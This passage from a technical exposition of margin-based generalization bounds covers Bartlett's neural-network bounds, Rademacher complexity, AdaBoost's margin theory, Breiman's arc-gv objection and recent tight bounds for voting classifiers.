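The constants are large. If d is 100, the second term is about 0.29 with a million examples, but with ten thousand it exceeds 1 and the bound is useless. The bound is more useful for showing which quantities matter, since the number of weights enters only through d. For some distributions, an error estimate that uses only the number of training mistakes cannot improve on the VC bound by more than logarithmic factors. Bartlett's bound avoids this limitation by also using the size of the outputs, as Vapnik had done earlier for linear classifiers.

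The proof begins by clipping every output to the range from −γ to γ. If a training example has a margin of at least γ, its clipped output is γy. If f misclassifies an example, the clipped output is at least γ away from γy.

We can compare the training sample with an imagined second sample of n examples from the same distribution. If R(f) were well above the fraction of low margins in the training sample, f would probably make many more mistakes on the second sample than it has low margins on the first. So we only need to show that such a discrepancy is unlikely. Because both samples come from the same distribution, tossing a coin for each i to decide whether to swap their ith examples doesn't change the probability of a discrepancy. For one fixed function, a large discrepancy occurs only if the coins fall very unevenly, and the probability of that decreases exponentially with n.

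The class may contain infinitely many functions, so the proof uses a finite list called a cover. Every clipped function in the class is less than γ/2 from some member of the cover at all 2n points. Let g be a member that is this close to the clipped version of f. Then g is more than γ/2 from γy where f makes a mistake, and less than γ/2 from γy where f has a margin of at least γ. Any discrepancy for f is therefore also a discrepancy for g, so the proof has to rule out large discrepancies only for the functions in the cover. If there are N of them, this adds a term of order √(ln(N/δ)/n) to the bound.

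Without a margin this step would fail, because a tiny change to f could change the predicted label. Finally, a theorem of Alon and colleagues shows that ln N is at most about d times the product of the two logarithms in the bound. The theorem applies to functions with finitely many values, so the proof rounds the clipped outputs. Rounding and covering both use up some of the margin, so the bound contains fat(γ/16) instead of fat(γ).

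### From a limit on the weights to a limit on the dimension

A two-layer network computes a weighted sum of its hidden units' outputs. Suppose these outputs lie between −1 and 1, and the weights are nonnegative and sum to one. Then, by Maurey's lemma, a simple average of a few hidden units approximates the whole network, however many units it has.

We can prove this by drawing k hidden units at random, each time choosing a unit with probability equal to its weight, and averaging their outputs. At every input, this average has expected value equal to the network's output and variance at most 1/k. The mean squared difference on the sample, averaged over all draws, is therefore at most 1/k, so at least one draw has a mean squared difference of 1/k or less. For example, some average of 100 units is within 0.1 of the network in root mean square, however many hidden units the network has. A negative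 weight can be made positive by flipping the sign of its unit. If the absolute weights sum to A rather than 1, the error grows by a factor of A, so an accuracy of γ needs about A²/γ² units.

According to *Theorems of Carathéodory, Helly, and Tverberg without dimension* (2018), Maurey's argument appeared in 1981 in a paper by Pisier. No bound that is independent of dimension can have a better rate than 1/√k. The equal-weight average of N perpendicular unit vectors shows this, since any average of k of them is at least √(1/k − 1/N) away from it, which approaches 1/√k as N grows. In low dimensions the constant can be smaller, and Tinarrage (2026), in *Sharp approximate Carathéodory theorem and application to iterated Delaunay refinement*, found the best constant for every dimension. For example, for points in a disc of radius 1, some average of two points is always within 0.5 of the target,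 while the general formula gives 0.71.

The lemma turns a cover of the hidden units into a cover of the networks. If N₁ functions cover all possible hidden units, the averages of k of them cover all the networks, and there are at most N₁^k such averages. So ln N is at most k ln N₁, with k of order A²/γ². In the other direction, a class that shatters d points needs a cover whose size grows exponentially with d. Comparing the two, and ignoring logarithmic factors, gives

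fat(γ) for the networks ≤ c (A²/γ²) × fat(γ/(32A)) for the hidden units.

With p inputs and no limit on the weights into the hidden units, the hidden units have a fat-shattering dimension of about p. The networks then have a fat-shattering dimension of about A²p/γ², which does not depend on the number of hidden units. This result also covers networks with hidden threshold units, for which Bartlett proved a lower bound on the VC dimension in 1993.

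If the inputs lie between −1 and 1 and the absolute weights into each hidden unit also sum to at most A, the dimension is about A⁶ ln p/γ⁴. For a fixed γ, the second term of the error bound is then of order

A³ √(ln p / n),

ignoring logarithms of A and n. Going from a thousand inputs to a million raises this term by only about 40 per cent, but doubling A multiplies it by eight.

### The cost of depth

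The same inequality applies to each further layer. Every layer multiplies the dimension by A²/γ², and it also requires the dimension of the layer below at a scale smaller by a factor proportional to A. A single layer has a dimension that grows as A²/γ². For two layers this becomes (A²/γ²)(A⁴/γ²) = A⁶/γ⁴, and for three layers A¹²/γ⁶. In general, a network with ℓ layers has a dimension of about

(cA)^(ℓ(ℓ+1)) ln p / γ^(2ℓ).

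The second term of the error bound is proportional to the square root of this, so it grows as A to the power ℓ(ℓ + 1)/2. In a five-layer network, doubling A multiplies the term by 2¹⁵, or 32,768, and offsetting that would take about a billion times as many examples. Limiting the weights removes the bound's dependence on the number of units in each layer, but the bound then grows so quickly with depth that it soon becomes useless unless the weights are very small.

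### Weight decay and early stopping

Bartlett argued that these results support two common heuristics, weight decay and early stopping. Weight decay adds a penalty on the size of the weights to the training loss. Early stopping ends training before the weights have grown far beyond their small starting values. One version of the theorem holds for all values of A at once, and its second term depends on the network's own weights. Minimising this bound means minimising a measure of training error plus a penalty that increases with the size of the weights.

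The bound supports weight decay and early stopping only qualitatively. It depends on the largest sum of absolute weights into any unit, while weight decay usually penalises the sum of the squared weights. It is also too loose to use for choosing the strength of the penalty or when to stop training. The result explains why networks generalised well only if trained networks have both small weights and small squared error, and the 1996 paper contains no measurements of trained networks.

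In some cases, a good fit to the data forces the weights to be small. Gamarnik, Kızıldağ and Zadik (2021), in *Self-Regularity of Non-Negative Output Weights for Overparameterized Two-Layer Neural Networks*, consider networks with nonnegative output weights and sigmoid units whose outputs lie between 0 and 1. If the inputs have a symmetric distribution, each hidden unit outputs at least 1/2 on at least half of them, so a large total output weight would produce outputs too large to fit the labels. Let M be the average absolute value of the labels and s the root-mean-square training error. Then, with high probability, the output weights sum to at most

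3(1 + e)(s + 2M),

provided that the sample is large enough, which takes a number of examples polynomial in the number of inputs. With M = 1 and s = 0.1 the limit is 23.4. It holds for any number of hidden units and any training algorithm, even if the weights into the hidden units are enormous.

The result requires nonnegative output weights. Otherwise we could add two identical hidden units with output weights of 1,000 and −1,000. They cancel, so the function stays the same, but the sum of the absolute output weights rises by 2,000. Bartlett's theorem still gives the better bound for this function, because the network without the extra units computes the same function, but a user who calculates the bound from the trained weights will get the worse one.

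### Rademacher complexity

Bartlett and Mendelson reached margin bounds by a simpler route in 2002. Attach a random sign σᵢ, equally likely to be +1 or −1, to each of the n inputs. The Rademacher complexity of a class F is

Rad(F) = E[ sup over f in F of (1/n) Σ σᵢ f(xᵢ) ],

where the average is over both the sample and the signs. (Bartlett and Mendelson take the absolute value of the sum and multiply it by two, which affects only the constants below.)

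A class with a single function has a complexity of zero. The class containing just the constants +1 and −1 has a complexity of about 0.08 for n = 100, because a hundred coin tosses rarely split evenly. A class of functions with values ±1 that can match every pattern of signs has a complexity of 1. For any class with values ±1, Rad(F) is at most of order √(d/n), where d is the VC dimension, so a bound based on Rad(F) is never much worse than the VC bound. It can be much better because it depends on the distribution of the inputs.

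When outputs are bounded, one sample and one draw of the signs give a good estimate of the complexity. But finding the function that best matches the signs is a hard optimisation problem for most interesting classes. Bartlett and Mendelson therefore calculate the complexity of large classes from that of simpler ones, mainly with three facts.

The first is that taking weighted averages does not increase complexity. For fixed signs, the sum Σ σᵢ f(xᵢ) for a weighted average of functions is the same weighted average of their sums, so it cannot exceed the largest of them. The convex hull of a class, which contains all weighted averages of its members, therefore has the same complexity as the class. This fact replaces Maurey's lemma and the covers, and applies directly to voting classifiers.

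Another fact concerns the loss. A function φ is Lipschitz with constant L if changing its argument by t changes its value by at most Lt. Applying φ to every function in F gives a class with complexity at most L Rad(F). To see why, look at the sign attached to one input x, and let S(f) be the contribution of all the others. Averaging over that one sign gives

½ sup over f and g of [S(f) + S(g) + φ(f(x)) − φ(g(x))].

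The difference between the two values of φ is at most L|f(x) − g(x)|. Exchanging f and g leaves S(f) + S(g) unchanged, so we may assume that f(x) is the larger and write this bound as L f(x) − L g(x). The result is what we would have had with L f(x) in place of φ(f(x)). Repeating the step for every input proves the claim. The argument also works for a loss φ(yᵢ f(xᵢ)), since multiplying by a label of ±1 does not change the Lipschitz constant.

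The third fact is that linear functions with small weights have low complexity in any number of dimensions. Let f(x) = w·x, where w has Euclidean length at most B and every input has length at most r. The best w points in the direction of Σ σᵢxᵢ, so

Rad(F) = (B/n) E‖Σ σᵢxᵢ‖ ≤ (B/n) √(E‖Σ σᵢxᵢ‖²) ≤ Br/√n.

The last step holds because the products σᵢσⱼ average to zero when i and j differ, which leaves only the squared lengths of the n vectors. The result does not depend on the number of inputs, so it extends to kernel methods, which can use infinitely many features.

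If B instead limits the sum of the absolute weights, and each input lies between −r and r, the complexity is of order Br√(ln p/n). A function within this limit is B times a weighted average of the p inputs and their negatives, so by the first fact we only need to consider the best of those 2p functions.

### The margin bound

The ramp loss, which falls from 1 to 0 as the margin rises from 0 to γ, also serves to prove a margin bound. The proof has five steps:

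1. Every mistake has a ramp loss of 1, so R(f) is at most the expected ramp loss of f.
2. Consider the largest amount, over all f in F, by which the expected ramp loss exceeds its average on the sample. Comparing the sample with an imaginary second one and swapping examples at random, as in the 1996 proof, shows that the expected value of this amount is at most twice the complexity of the class of ramp losses.
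3. Replacing one training example changes this largest amount by at most 1/n. By McDiarmid's inequality, it therefore exceeds its expected value by at most √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)), with probability at least 1 − δ.
4. The ramp loss has Lipschitz constant 1/γ, so the class of ramp losses has complexity at most Rad(F)/γ.
5. On the sample, the ramp loss is at most 1 for margins below γ and zero for all others.

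Together these steps show that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every f in F satisfies

R(f) ≤ (fraction of training examples with margin below γ) + (2/γ) Rad(F) + √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)).

For linear functions the middle term is at most 2Br/(γ√n). With B = r = 1, γ = 0.1, n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, the last two terms add up to 0.21. These functions have a fat-shattering dimension of (Br/γ)² if there are enough inputs, which is 25,600 at scale γ/16. The second term of the 1996 bound would then fall to 0.21 only with nearly 700 million examples.

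The ramp loss is a tool for the proof rather than for training, because it is not convex and, like the 0–1 loss, is flat at negative margins. The bound holds for all functions in F at once, so it applies however the classifier was found, whether by minimising the hinge loss, the squared loss or anything else.

As stated, the bound requires us to choose γ before seeing the data. *Empirical margin distributions and bounding the generalization error of combined classifiers* (Koltchinskii and Panchenko, 2008; technical report, 2000) lets us pick the best from a list of losses after training, but adds √(ln k/n) to the bound for the kth loss on the list. If the thresholds are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, even the tenth, about 0.001, adds only 0.015 when n = 10,000.

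They also made the bound grow much more slowly with depth. Suppose each unit applies an odd function with Lipschitz constant L, such as tanh, to its weighted sum. By the three facts, applying this function multiplies the complexity by at most L, and forming weighted sums of the results, with absolute weights adding up to at most A, multiplies it by at most A. Each layer thus contributes a factor of AL and no longer requires a finer scale in the layer below. For ℓ layers, the second term of the bound is proportional to (AL)^ℓ/γ, whereas in Bartlett's bound it was proportional to (AL)^(ℓ(ℓ+1)/2)/γ^ℓ. Doubling A in a five-layer network now multiplies the term by 32 instead of 32,768. The growth is still exponential in depth, and later work on deep networks replaced these sums of absolute weights with other measures of size, such as spectral norms.

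### How much the size of the weights can explain

For linear classifiers, the theory is now essentially complete. In *Tight Generalization Bounds for Large-Margin Halfspaces*, Larsen and Schalburg (2025) trace its development from a 1999 bound by Bartlett and John Shawe-Taylor, whose main term was of order ln n/(γ√n) for margin γ and sample size n. Bartlett and Mendelson's method removed the factor ln n, which is about 9 for n = 10,000. Larsen and Schalburg then found how the best possible bound depends on the margin, the sample size and the fraction of examples with low margins, up to a constant factor.

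Let B = r = 1 and let q be the fraction of training examples with margins of at most γ. Leaving out the terms that depend on δ, their bound exceeds q by a constant times

√(q ln(e/q)/(γ²n)) + ln(eγ²n)/(γ²n).

When q is a fixed positive fraction, this is of order 1/(γ√n), as in Bartlett and Mendelson's bound. When every training example has a margin above γ, only the second part remains, and for γ = 0.1 and a million examples that part is about 0.001, compared with 0.01 for 1/(γ√n).

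Results for linear functions with one output do not always carry over to layers with many outputs. *Initialization-Dependent Sample Complexity of Linear Predictors and Neural Networks* (Magen and Shamir, 2023) replaces the weight vector w with a matrix whose squared entries sum to at most B², and feeds its outputs into a fixed Lipschitz function. Learning a single linear function to accuracy ε takes about B²/ε² examples. With the matrix, the number of examples can be exponential in B²/ε². This number does not depend on how many weights there are, but with B = 1 and ε = 0.1 the exponent is about 100, up to constants and logarithmic factors.

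An ordinary hidden layer does not have this problem, because it applies the same function to each output separately and then takes a weighted sum. When the same kind of norm is limited in such networks, Magen and Shamir prove bounds that are polynomial in B and 1/ε and do not depend on the number of hidden units.

In practice, training starts from random weights, so limiting how far the weights move may be more natural than limiting their final size. For a single linear function this makes no real difference, because it shifts the set of permitted weights without enlarging it. For a matrix followed by a general Lipschitz function, Magen and Shamir show that no bound independent of the number of weights is possible, even if the starting matrix can stretch its inputs only slightly. They prove such a bound for networks with one hidden layer if each unit applies a smooth function, but it is not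 known whether smoothness is necessary.

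## Margins as an explanation of boosting

The margin bound applies to a vote among any number of trees, because averaging classifiers does not increase Rademacher complexity. In 1998, Schapire, Freund, Bartlett and Lee used a bound of this kind to explain why AdaBoost often keeps improving after it fits its training data perfectly. Leo Breiman raised a serious objection within a year. Researchers did not find the exact form of the bound for AdaBoost until 2026.

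### The algorithm

Freund and Schapire published AdaBoost in 1997. It needs a base learner, which can be any method that takes a weighted sample and returns a classifier with outputs +1 and −1. Let D_t(i) be the weight of example i in round t.

1. Set D₁(i) = 1/n for every example.
2. In each round t = 1, …, T, run the base learner on the sample with weights D_t to get a classifier h_t.
3. Add up the weights of the examples that h_t misclassifies. The total is its weighted error ε_t.
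4. Give h_t the voting weight w_t = ½ ln((1 − ε_t)/ε_t).
5. Multiply the weight of each example by e^(−w_t) if h_t labels it correctly and by e^(w_t) if not. Then divide all the weights by their sum, Z_t, to get D_{t+1}.
6. After the last round, predict the sign of w₁h₁(x) + … + w_T h_T(x).

Suppose there are ten examples and h₁ misclassifies three, so that ε₁ = 0.3 and w₁ = 0.42. The weight of each misclassified example rises from 0.1 to 0.167, and the weight of each other example falls to 0.071. The three misclassified examples now have half the total weight. In every round, the examples that h_t misclassifies end up with half the weight, whatever ε_t is, so h_t is no better than guessing on the new weights and the base learner has to find a different classifier.

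AdaBoost weights each example in proportion to e^(−s), where s is the sum of w_t y h_t(x) over the rounds so far. Dividing s by the sum of the voting weights w_t gives the example's margin. AdaBoost therefore gives the most weight to the examples with the smallest margins, even when every margin is positive and the training error is zero.

### Improvement after a perfect fit

Freund and Schapire first bounded the gap between training and test error by a term of order √(Td/n), ignoring logarithms, where T is the number of rounds, d is the VC dimension of the base classifiers and n is the sample size. Because this term grows with T, the bound suggests that AdaBoost should stop soon after it fits the sample. But in the letter-recognition experiment of Schapire and colleagues, the training error was already zero at round 5, and the test error still fell from 8.4 per cent at that round to 3.1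 per cent at round 1,000.

The margins changed during those 995 rounds, even though the training error could not. With 26 letters, the margin is the total voting weight for the correct letter minus the highest total for any wrong one. After five rounds, 7.7 per cent of the training examples had margins below 0.5, and after 100 rounds none did.

Schapire and colleagues also tried bagging, Breiman's method of training each tree on a random resample of the data and giving all trees an equal vote. Bagging with 1,000 trees had a test error of 6.6 per cent. It gave many examples the largest possible margin, 1, but left more examples with margins near zero than AdaBoost did. AdaBoost reduced some of the largest margins and raised the smallest ones.

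A rival explanation was that voting works by reducing variance, the part of the error that depends on which training sample was drawn. This accounts for much of bagging's success, but not all of boosting's. On the artificial dataset ringnorm, boosting single-split trees reduced the error from 40.6 to 12.2 per cent, while the variance, by Breiman's definition, rose from 6.7 to 8.0 per cent. Schapire and colleagues did not check whether this rise was statistically significant, but the improvement clearly did not come from a large fall in variance.

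### A bound without the number of voters

The bound applies to any voting classifier f, however many base classifiers it combines. Suppose first that the base classifiers come from a finite set H. The proof replaces f with a much simpler vote g, the unweighted average of N base classifiers drawn at random according to their weights in f, as in the proof of Maurey's lemma.

At any input, g has expected value f(x). By a standard inequality for averages of independent draws (the Chernoff bound), the probability that g exceeds f by more than γ/2 at that input is at most e^(−Nγ²/8). The same limit applies to the probability that it falls short by more than γ/2. The rest of the argument has three steps:

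1. If f misclassifies a new example, its margin under f is at most zero, so its margin under g is probably at most γ/2. Hence R(f) is at most the probability that g has a margin of at most γ/2, plus e^(−Nγ²/8).
2. There are at most |H|^N possible averages g. A union bound, which adds up the probabilities of failure over all of them, shows that for every g the fraction of low margins on the sample is close to the probability of a low margin on new data. The difference is of order √(N ln|H|/n).
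3. If an example's margin under f is above γ, its margin under g is probably above γ/2. So the fraction of training examples with margins of at most γ/2 under g is, on average, no more than the fraction with margins of at most γ under f, plus another e^(−Nγ²/8).

A larger N makes g a better copy of f but increases the number of possible averages. Choosing N of order (ln n)/γ² balances the two costs. With probability at least 1 − δ, every voting classifier then satisfies

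R(f) ≤ (fraction of training examples with margin at most γ) + c √( ln n ln|H| / (γ²n) + ln(1/δ)/n ),

where c is a constant. For an infinite class of VC dimension d, the proof counts only the different ways in which the averages can label the sample, and d ln²(n/d) takes the place of ln n ln|H|.

The bound no longer depends on the number of voters, but it still depends on the complexity of a single voter, and the margin has to be large enough to offset that complexity. Schapire and colleagues illustrate this with classifiers that give one label at a single point and the opposite label everywhere else. Together with the two constant classifiers, they have a VC dimension of only 3. Yet a vote of 2n of these classifiers can fit any labels on n different inputs, and is tied everywhere else. Every training margin in that vote is 1/n, which is far too small for the bound to give a useful guarantee.

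The bound is also informative only when the sample is large. With a million possible base classifiers, γ = 0.5 and δ = 0.01, the explicit version in the proof adds 0.93 to the fraction of training examples with low margins when n is 1,000, 0.35 when n is 10,000 and 0.12 when n is 100,000. Schapire and colleagues acknowledge that their bounds become meaningful only with tens of thousands of examples and that AdaBoost does much better in practice than the bounds predict. They offer the theory as a qualitative explanation of the error curves.

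### How quickly AdaBoost raises margins

A separate theorem shows that large margins are a consequence of the algorithm. If an example has a margin of at most γ, then its sum s is at most γ(w₁ + … + w_T), so the quantity

e^(γ(w₁ + … + w_T)) × e^(−s)

is at least 1. The fraction of such examples is therefore at most the average of this quantity over the sample. Step 5 of the algorithm implies that the average of e^(−s) is the product of all the Z_t, and Z_t works out as 2√(ε_t(1 − ε_t)). Substituting the formula for w_t gives

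(fraction of training examples with margin at most γ) ≤ the product over all rounds of 2 √( ε_t^(1−γ) (1 − ε_t)^(1+γ) ).

If every base classifier has a weighted error of 0.3 and γ is 0.1, each round multiplies the bound by about 0.956. After 100 rounds, at most 1.1 per cent of the training examples have margins of 0.1 or less. With 10,000 examples, the bound falls below one example after 206 rounds, so every margin is above 0.1 from then on.

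The edge κ, which is 0.2 in this example, is how far the base classifiers' error falls below 1/2. The fraction of examples with margins below γ shrinks exponentially for any γ up to κ, and in this example for γ up to about 0.206. Margins about twice as large are possible. If, for every weighting of the sample, some base classifier has an edge of at least κ, then by von Neumann's minimax theorem some vote has a margin of at least 2κ on every example.

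In practice the weighted errors rise as AdaBoost concentrates on harder examples, and they may approach 1/2. Schapire and colleagues did not determine when they rise slowly enough for the theorem to be useful. Their two theorems together imply that boosting can fail only if there are too few examples for the complexity of the base classifiers or if the weighted errors rise too fast.

### Breiman's objection

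If large margins are what matters, an algorithm that makes them larger should do better. Breiman (1999) tested this in *Prediction Games and Arcing Algorithms* with a variant of AdaBoost called arc-gv. Let ρ be the smallest margin on the training sample under the vote so far. Arc-gv uses the voting weight

w_t = ½ ln((1 − ε_t)/ε_t) − ½ ln((1 + ρ)/(1 − ρ)).

With ε_t = 0.3 and ρ = 0.2, arc-gv's weight is 0.22, compared with 0.42 for AdaBoost. The weight reaches zero when ρ is 0.4, the value of 2κ for this error. If the base learner always finds the classifier with the largest edge, the minimum margin of arc-gv converges to the largest value that any vote can achieve.

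Breiman also proved a sharper bound, of order ln n ln|H|/(γ²n), for votes in which every training margin is at least γ. This is roughly the square of the second term in the 1998 bound, and therefore much smaller when both are below 1. He argued that if the 1998 bound was evidence that margins in general matter, his own was stronger evidence that the minimum margin matters. By that reasoning, arc-gv should have been the best boosting algorithm. In his experiments it produced larger minimum margins than AdaBoost, and larger margins throughout the sample, but its test error was higher in almost every case. He concluded that the margin explanation "is not complete".

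### Deeper trees

Both bounds depend on the margins and the complexity of the base classifiers. Breiman had tried to hold complexity constant by using trees with a fixed number of leaves. Reyzin and Schapire (2006), in *How Boosting the Margin Can Also Boost Classifier Complexity*, repeated his experiments with 16-leaf trees and 500 rounds of boosting, and also measured the depth of the trees. The figures are averages over ten random splits of each dataset, with AdaBoost first and arc-gv second.

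| Dataset | Test error (%) | Minimum margin | Tree depth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Breast cancer | 2.46 / 3.04 | 0.61 / 0.64 | 7.86 / 9.71 |
| Ionosphere | 3.46 / 7.69 | 0.77 / 0.97 | 7.23 / 8.89 |
| Digits 1 and 7 | 0.96 / 1.76 | 0.88 / 0.95 | 7.41 / 7.47 |
| Digits 4 and 9 | 2.04 / 2.38 | 0.49 / 0.53 | 6.70 / 7.39 |
| Splice (DNA) | 3.18 / 3.45 | 0.42 / 0.46 | 6.67 / 7.12 |

They confirmed Breiman's finding but also found that arc-gv had built deeper trees than AdaBoost on every dataset. A deeper tree applies a longer series of tests before it reaches a prediction, and allowing greater depth makes many more 16-leaf trees possible. Arc-gv's individual trees also overfitted slightly more. On the breast cancer data, the average gap between a tree's test error and training error was 4.1 percentage points for arc-gv and 3.5 for AdaBoost.

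Tree depth does not explain all the results in the table. On the digits 1 and 7, the two algorithms built trees of almost the same depth, and the gaps between test and training error were 2.0 and 1.9 points, yet arc-gv's test error was nearly twice as high.

Reyzin and Schapire then used decision stumps, which are single-split trees and so all have about the same complexity. After 100 rounds, AdaBoost had lower test error than arc-gv on four of the five datasets, but the differences were small, such as 6.79 per cent against 7.22 on splice and 1.10 against 1.12 on the digits 1 and 7. Arc-gv had the larger minimum margin on three datasets, but AdaBoost's average margin was two to four times as large on all five. When arc-gv could not choose more complex base classifiers, it raised the lowest margins by lowering most of the others.

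### From the minimum margin to the whole distribution

In *On the Margin Explanation of Boosting Algorithms*, Wang, Sugiyama and colleagues point out two gaps in the reply. First, Breiman's bound used only the minimum margin but was still sharper than the 1998 bound, which used the whole distribution of margins, so with stumps the theory still gave arc-gv the better bound. Second, the average margin, which Reyzin and Schapire had compared, does not appear in the 1998 bound. Wang and colleagues proved a bound that is always at least as good as Breiman's and depends on a threshold chosen from the whole distribution of margins. In their experiments, AdaBoost usually did better than arc-gv by this measure too.

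Gao and Zhou (2010) found a simpler bound with the same property in *On the Doubt about Margin Explanation of Boosting*. Let q be the fraction of training examples with margins below γ, and let A = ln n ln|H|/(γ²n). Leaving out the terms that depend on δ,

R(f) ≤ q + c(√(qA) + A).

When q is zero, this is Breiman's bound, and when q is a fixed positive fraction, it has the same order as the 1998 bound. It holds for every γ at once, so we can choose the γ that gives the lowest value.

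Suppose there are a million examples and a million possible base classifiers, and set c to 1. If the smallest margin is 0.02, using it as the threshold gives a bound of 0.48. If only one example in a thousand has a margin below 0.3, a threshold of 0.3 gives a bound of 0.005. A few examples with small margins do little harm, so an algorithm that raises those margins by lowering the others has no advantage in theory.

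### Gradient boosting

Many current boosting programs use trees that output real numbers instead of votes of +1 or −1. Grønlund, Kamma and Larsen (2020) compared one of them, LightGBM, with AdaBoost in *Margins are Insufficient for Explaining Gradient Boosting*. On a forest cover dataset, AdaBoost had much larger margins and shallower trees, so both factors in the arc-gv dispute favoured AdaBoost, but LightGBM had a slightly lower test error.

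This happens because of how the margin is normalised. To make the margins comparable, Grønlund and colleagues rescaled each tree so that its largest output in absolute value was 1 or −1. Only about one in 5,000 of LightGBM's outputs was then above 0.95 in absolute value, because each tree changed the scores of a few examples and barely changed the rest. If the first tree gives an example the correct score of 1 and later trees of equal weight give it 0, its margin after t rounds is 1/t, although no tree has given it a score of the wrong sign.

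Grønlund and colleagues proved a bound that allows for this by using the average of (h(x) − f(x))² to measure how much the trees disagree with the vote. In the favourable case where each example gets a score of 1 from one tree and 0 from all the others, the bound has a factor of 1/γ instead of 1/γ², which is 100 instead of 10,000 when γ = 0.01. For trees that vote +1 or −1, the average is 1 − f(x)², which is close to 1 when margins are small, so the bound for AdaBoost improves little. The new measure ranked the two programs correctly on the forest data, but this is weaker evidence than a successful prediction because Grønlund and colleagues designed the measure after seeing where the old one had failed.

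### Closing the gaps in the bound

*Margin-Based Generalization Lower Bounds for Boosted Classifiers* (2019) was the first to show how much margin bounds could still improve. It constructs distributions and base classes for which some vote with large margins has an error close to Gao and Zhou's bound. Grønlund and colleagues strengthened the construction in 2020. For finite base classes, the upper and lower bounds then differed by a factor of at most about √(ln n), which is 3 for n = 10,000 examples.

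Larsen and Schalburg (2025) removed this factor in November 2025, in *Tight Margin-Based Generalization Bounds for Voting Classifiers over Finite Hypothesis Sets*. With q as before, and again without the terms in δ, their bound is

R(f) ≤ q + c( √( q ln(e/q) ln|H| / (γ²n) ) + ln(γ²n/ln|H|) ln|H| / (γ²n) ).

It matches the lower bound up to a constant, except possibly when n is exponentially large in a power of |H|.

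The improvement comes from refining a crude step in the 1998 proof. When the random average g replaces f, some examples cross the threshold. The 1998 proof included only the crossings that make the bound worse and chose N large enough to make them rare, which introduced the ln n. Larsen and Schalburg also count the crossings in the other direction. Similar crossings occur on the sample and on new data, so much of their effect cancels.

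Trees with numerical thresholds form an infinite class, so the VC dimension d has to replace ln|H|. Since Gao and Zhou's work, the best bound for such classes had contained the product ln(n/d) ln n. In February 2025, *Improved Margin Generalization Bounds for Voting Classifiers* (Høgsgaard and Larsen) reduced this product to ln x (ln ln x)², where x = γ²n/d. It is not yet known whether the term containing q can be improved for infinite classes as it was for finite ones.

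### The exact rate for AdaBoost

For AdaBoost itself the case q = 0 is enough, because all its margins exceed κ/2 after (ln n)/κ² rounds if every base classifier has an edge of at least κ. With κ = 0.2 and 10,000 examples, that takes about 230 rounds. In July 2026 Høgsgaard (2026) removed the last surplus factor, (ln ln x)², in *Tight Generalization Bound for AdaBoost*. With probability at least 1 − δ, the classification error of AdaBoost is at most of order

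d ln(nκ²/d) / (nκ²) + ln(1/δ)/n,

and in the worst case it is that large.

Høgsgaard supposes that some vote has margins above γ on all n training examples but an error of at least ε on new data. Earlier proofs compared the training sample with an imagined second sample of the same size. His second sample has only m = εn/2 examples, and he considers the unlikely event that the vote gets all of them wrong, which has probability at least ε^m. If such a vote exists with probability P, the combined event has probability at least ε^m P. He can therefore prove that P is small by showing that the combined event has probability much less than ε^m.

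We now pool the two samples. Since all n + m examples come from the same distribution, every set of m of them is equally likely to be the second sample. We call a set of m examples admissible if some vote gets all of them wrong and has margins above γ on the other n. The combined event can occur only if the second sample is admissible, so we next count the admissible sets.

In such a set the margins are at most zero, and outside it they are above γ. This gap limits how varied the admissible sets can be. Suppose the sets can pick out every subset of some k examples. Then for any pattern of signs on those examples, some vote has margins above γ where the sign is + and at most zero where it is −. After subtracting γ/2, each margin matches the sign in the pattern and has absolute value at least γ/2. The Rademacher complexity of the votes on these k examples is therefore at least γ/2. But this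 complexity equals that of the base classifiers, which is at most of order √(d/k), so k is at most D = cd/γ² for some constant c.

A family of sets with VC dimension D has at most (e(n + m)/D)^D members, by a standard result called Sauer's lemma. Dividing by the number of ways to choose m examples, and then by ε^m, gives

P ≤ (e(n + m)/D)^D × 2^(−m).

The second factor dominates once m exceeds about D ln(n/D), so ε must be of order D ln(n/D)/n. For example, with ε = 0.1 and n = 1,000, the second sample has 50 examples. The chance that the vote misclassifies all of them may be as low as 10⁻⁵⁰, but the chance that the second sample is any particular set of 50 is below 10⁻⁶⁶.

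If the second sample also contained correctly labelled examples, their margins could be anywhere above zero, so there would be no gap to use. Høgsgaard writes that the idea for the proof arose in exchanges with ChatGPT 5.5, an OpenAI language model, and acknowledges its "significant contribution".

The theorem assumes that the base learner achieves the edge κ for every weighting of every sample. That excludes most problems with noisy labels. If an input appears in the sample with both labels, a weighting can put half the weight on each, and every base classifier then has an error of 1/2.

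### Why AdaBoost is not optimal

*AdaBoost is not an Optimal Weak to Strong Learner* (Høgsgaard, Larsen and Ritzert, 2023) gives the matching lower bound. It uses a population of about n/ln(nκ²/d) equally likely inputs, all with the label +1. The sample is larger than the population, but it probably misses about d/κ² of the inputs because many draws repeat earlier ones.

AdaBoost gives a positive weight to every training example in every round, so the weights can be used to identify which inputs are missing from the sample. Høgsgaard and colleagues construct a base learner that uses this information. Its classifiers always have the required edge on the weighted sample, but most of them are wrong slightly more often than right on the missing inputs. The final vote then mislabels about d/κ² inputs, and dividing by the size of the population gives the rate above.

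The construction works when κ is below some constant, d is at least of order ln(1/κ), and n lies between constant multiples of d/κ² and a double exponential in d. The upper limit on n hardly matters in practice, but the condition on d excludes the simplest base classes when the edge is small. The base learner is also designed to make its mistakes on inputs missing from the sample, which ordinary base learners are not designed to do.

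Other algorithms avoid the logarithm even with such a base learner. Larsen and Ritzert (2022), in *Optimal Weak to Strong Learning*, reached an error of order d/(nκ²) + ln(1/δ)/n and proved that no method can do better for every base class. Their algorithm runs a version of AdaBoost on about n^0.79 overlapping parts of the sample and takes a majority vote. Larsen showed in 2023 that bagging also works, with a number of resamples that grows only as ln(n/δ). Høgsgaard and Larsen reduced the number to three separate samples, though only for the error averaged over samples. Each run of AdaBoost uses only part of the data, so the base learner can no longer determine which inputs are missing from the full sample.

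The table compares these results for votes with all margins above γ, leaving out the terms in δ. The last column uses d = 10, γ = 0.1 and ten million examples, and sets every constant to 1, so it is useful only for comparing the rows. For AdaBoost and the optimal algorithms, κ replaces γ.

| Source | Order of the error, with x = γ²n/d | Value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Schapire and colleagues | ln(n/d)/√x | 0.14 |
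| Gao and Zhou | ln(n/d) ln n/x | 0.022 |
| Høgsgaard and Larsen | ln x (ln ln x)²/x | 0.0045 |
| Høgsgaard (exact for AdaBoost) | ln x/x | 0.0009 |
| Larsen and Ritzert (optimal algorithm) | 1/x | 0.0001 |

With enough data, AdaBoost's large margins thus guarantee a low error, but not the lowest error possible with the same data and base learner. A better analysis of margins could not remove the logarithm, because AdaBoost actually makes that many mistakes in Høgsgaard and colleagues' example.

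### Simple base classifiers

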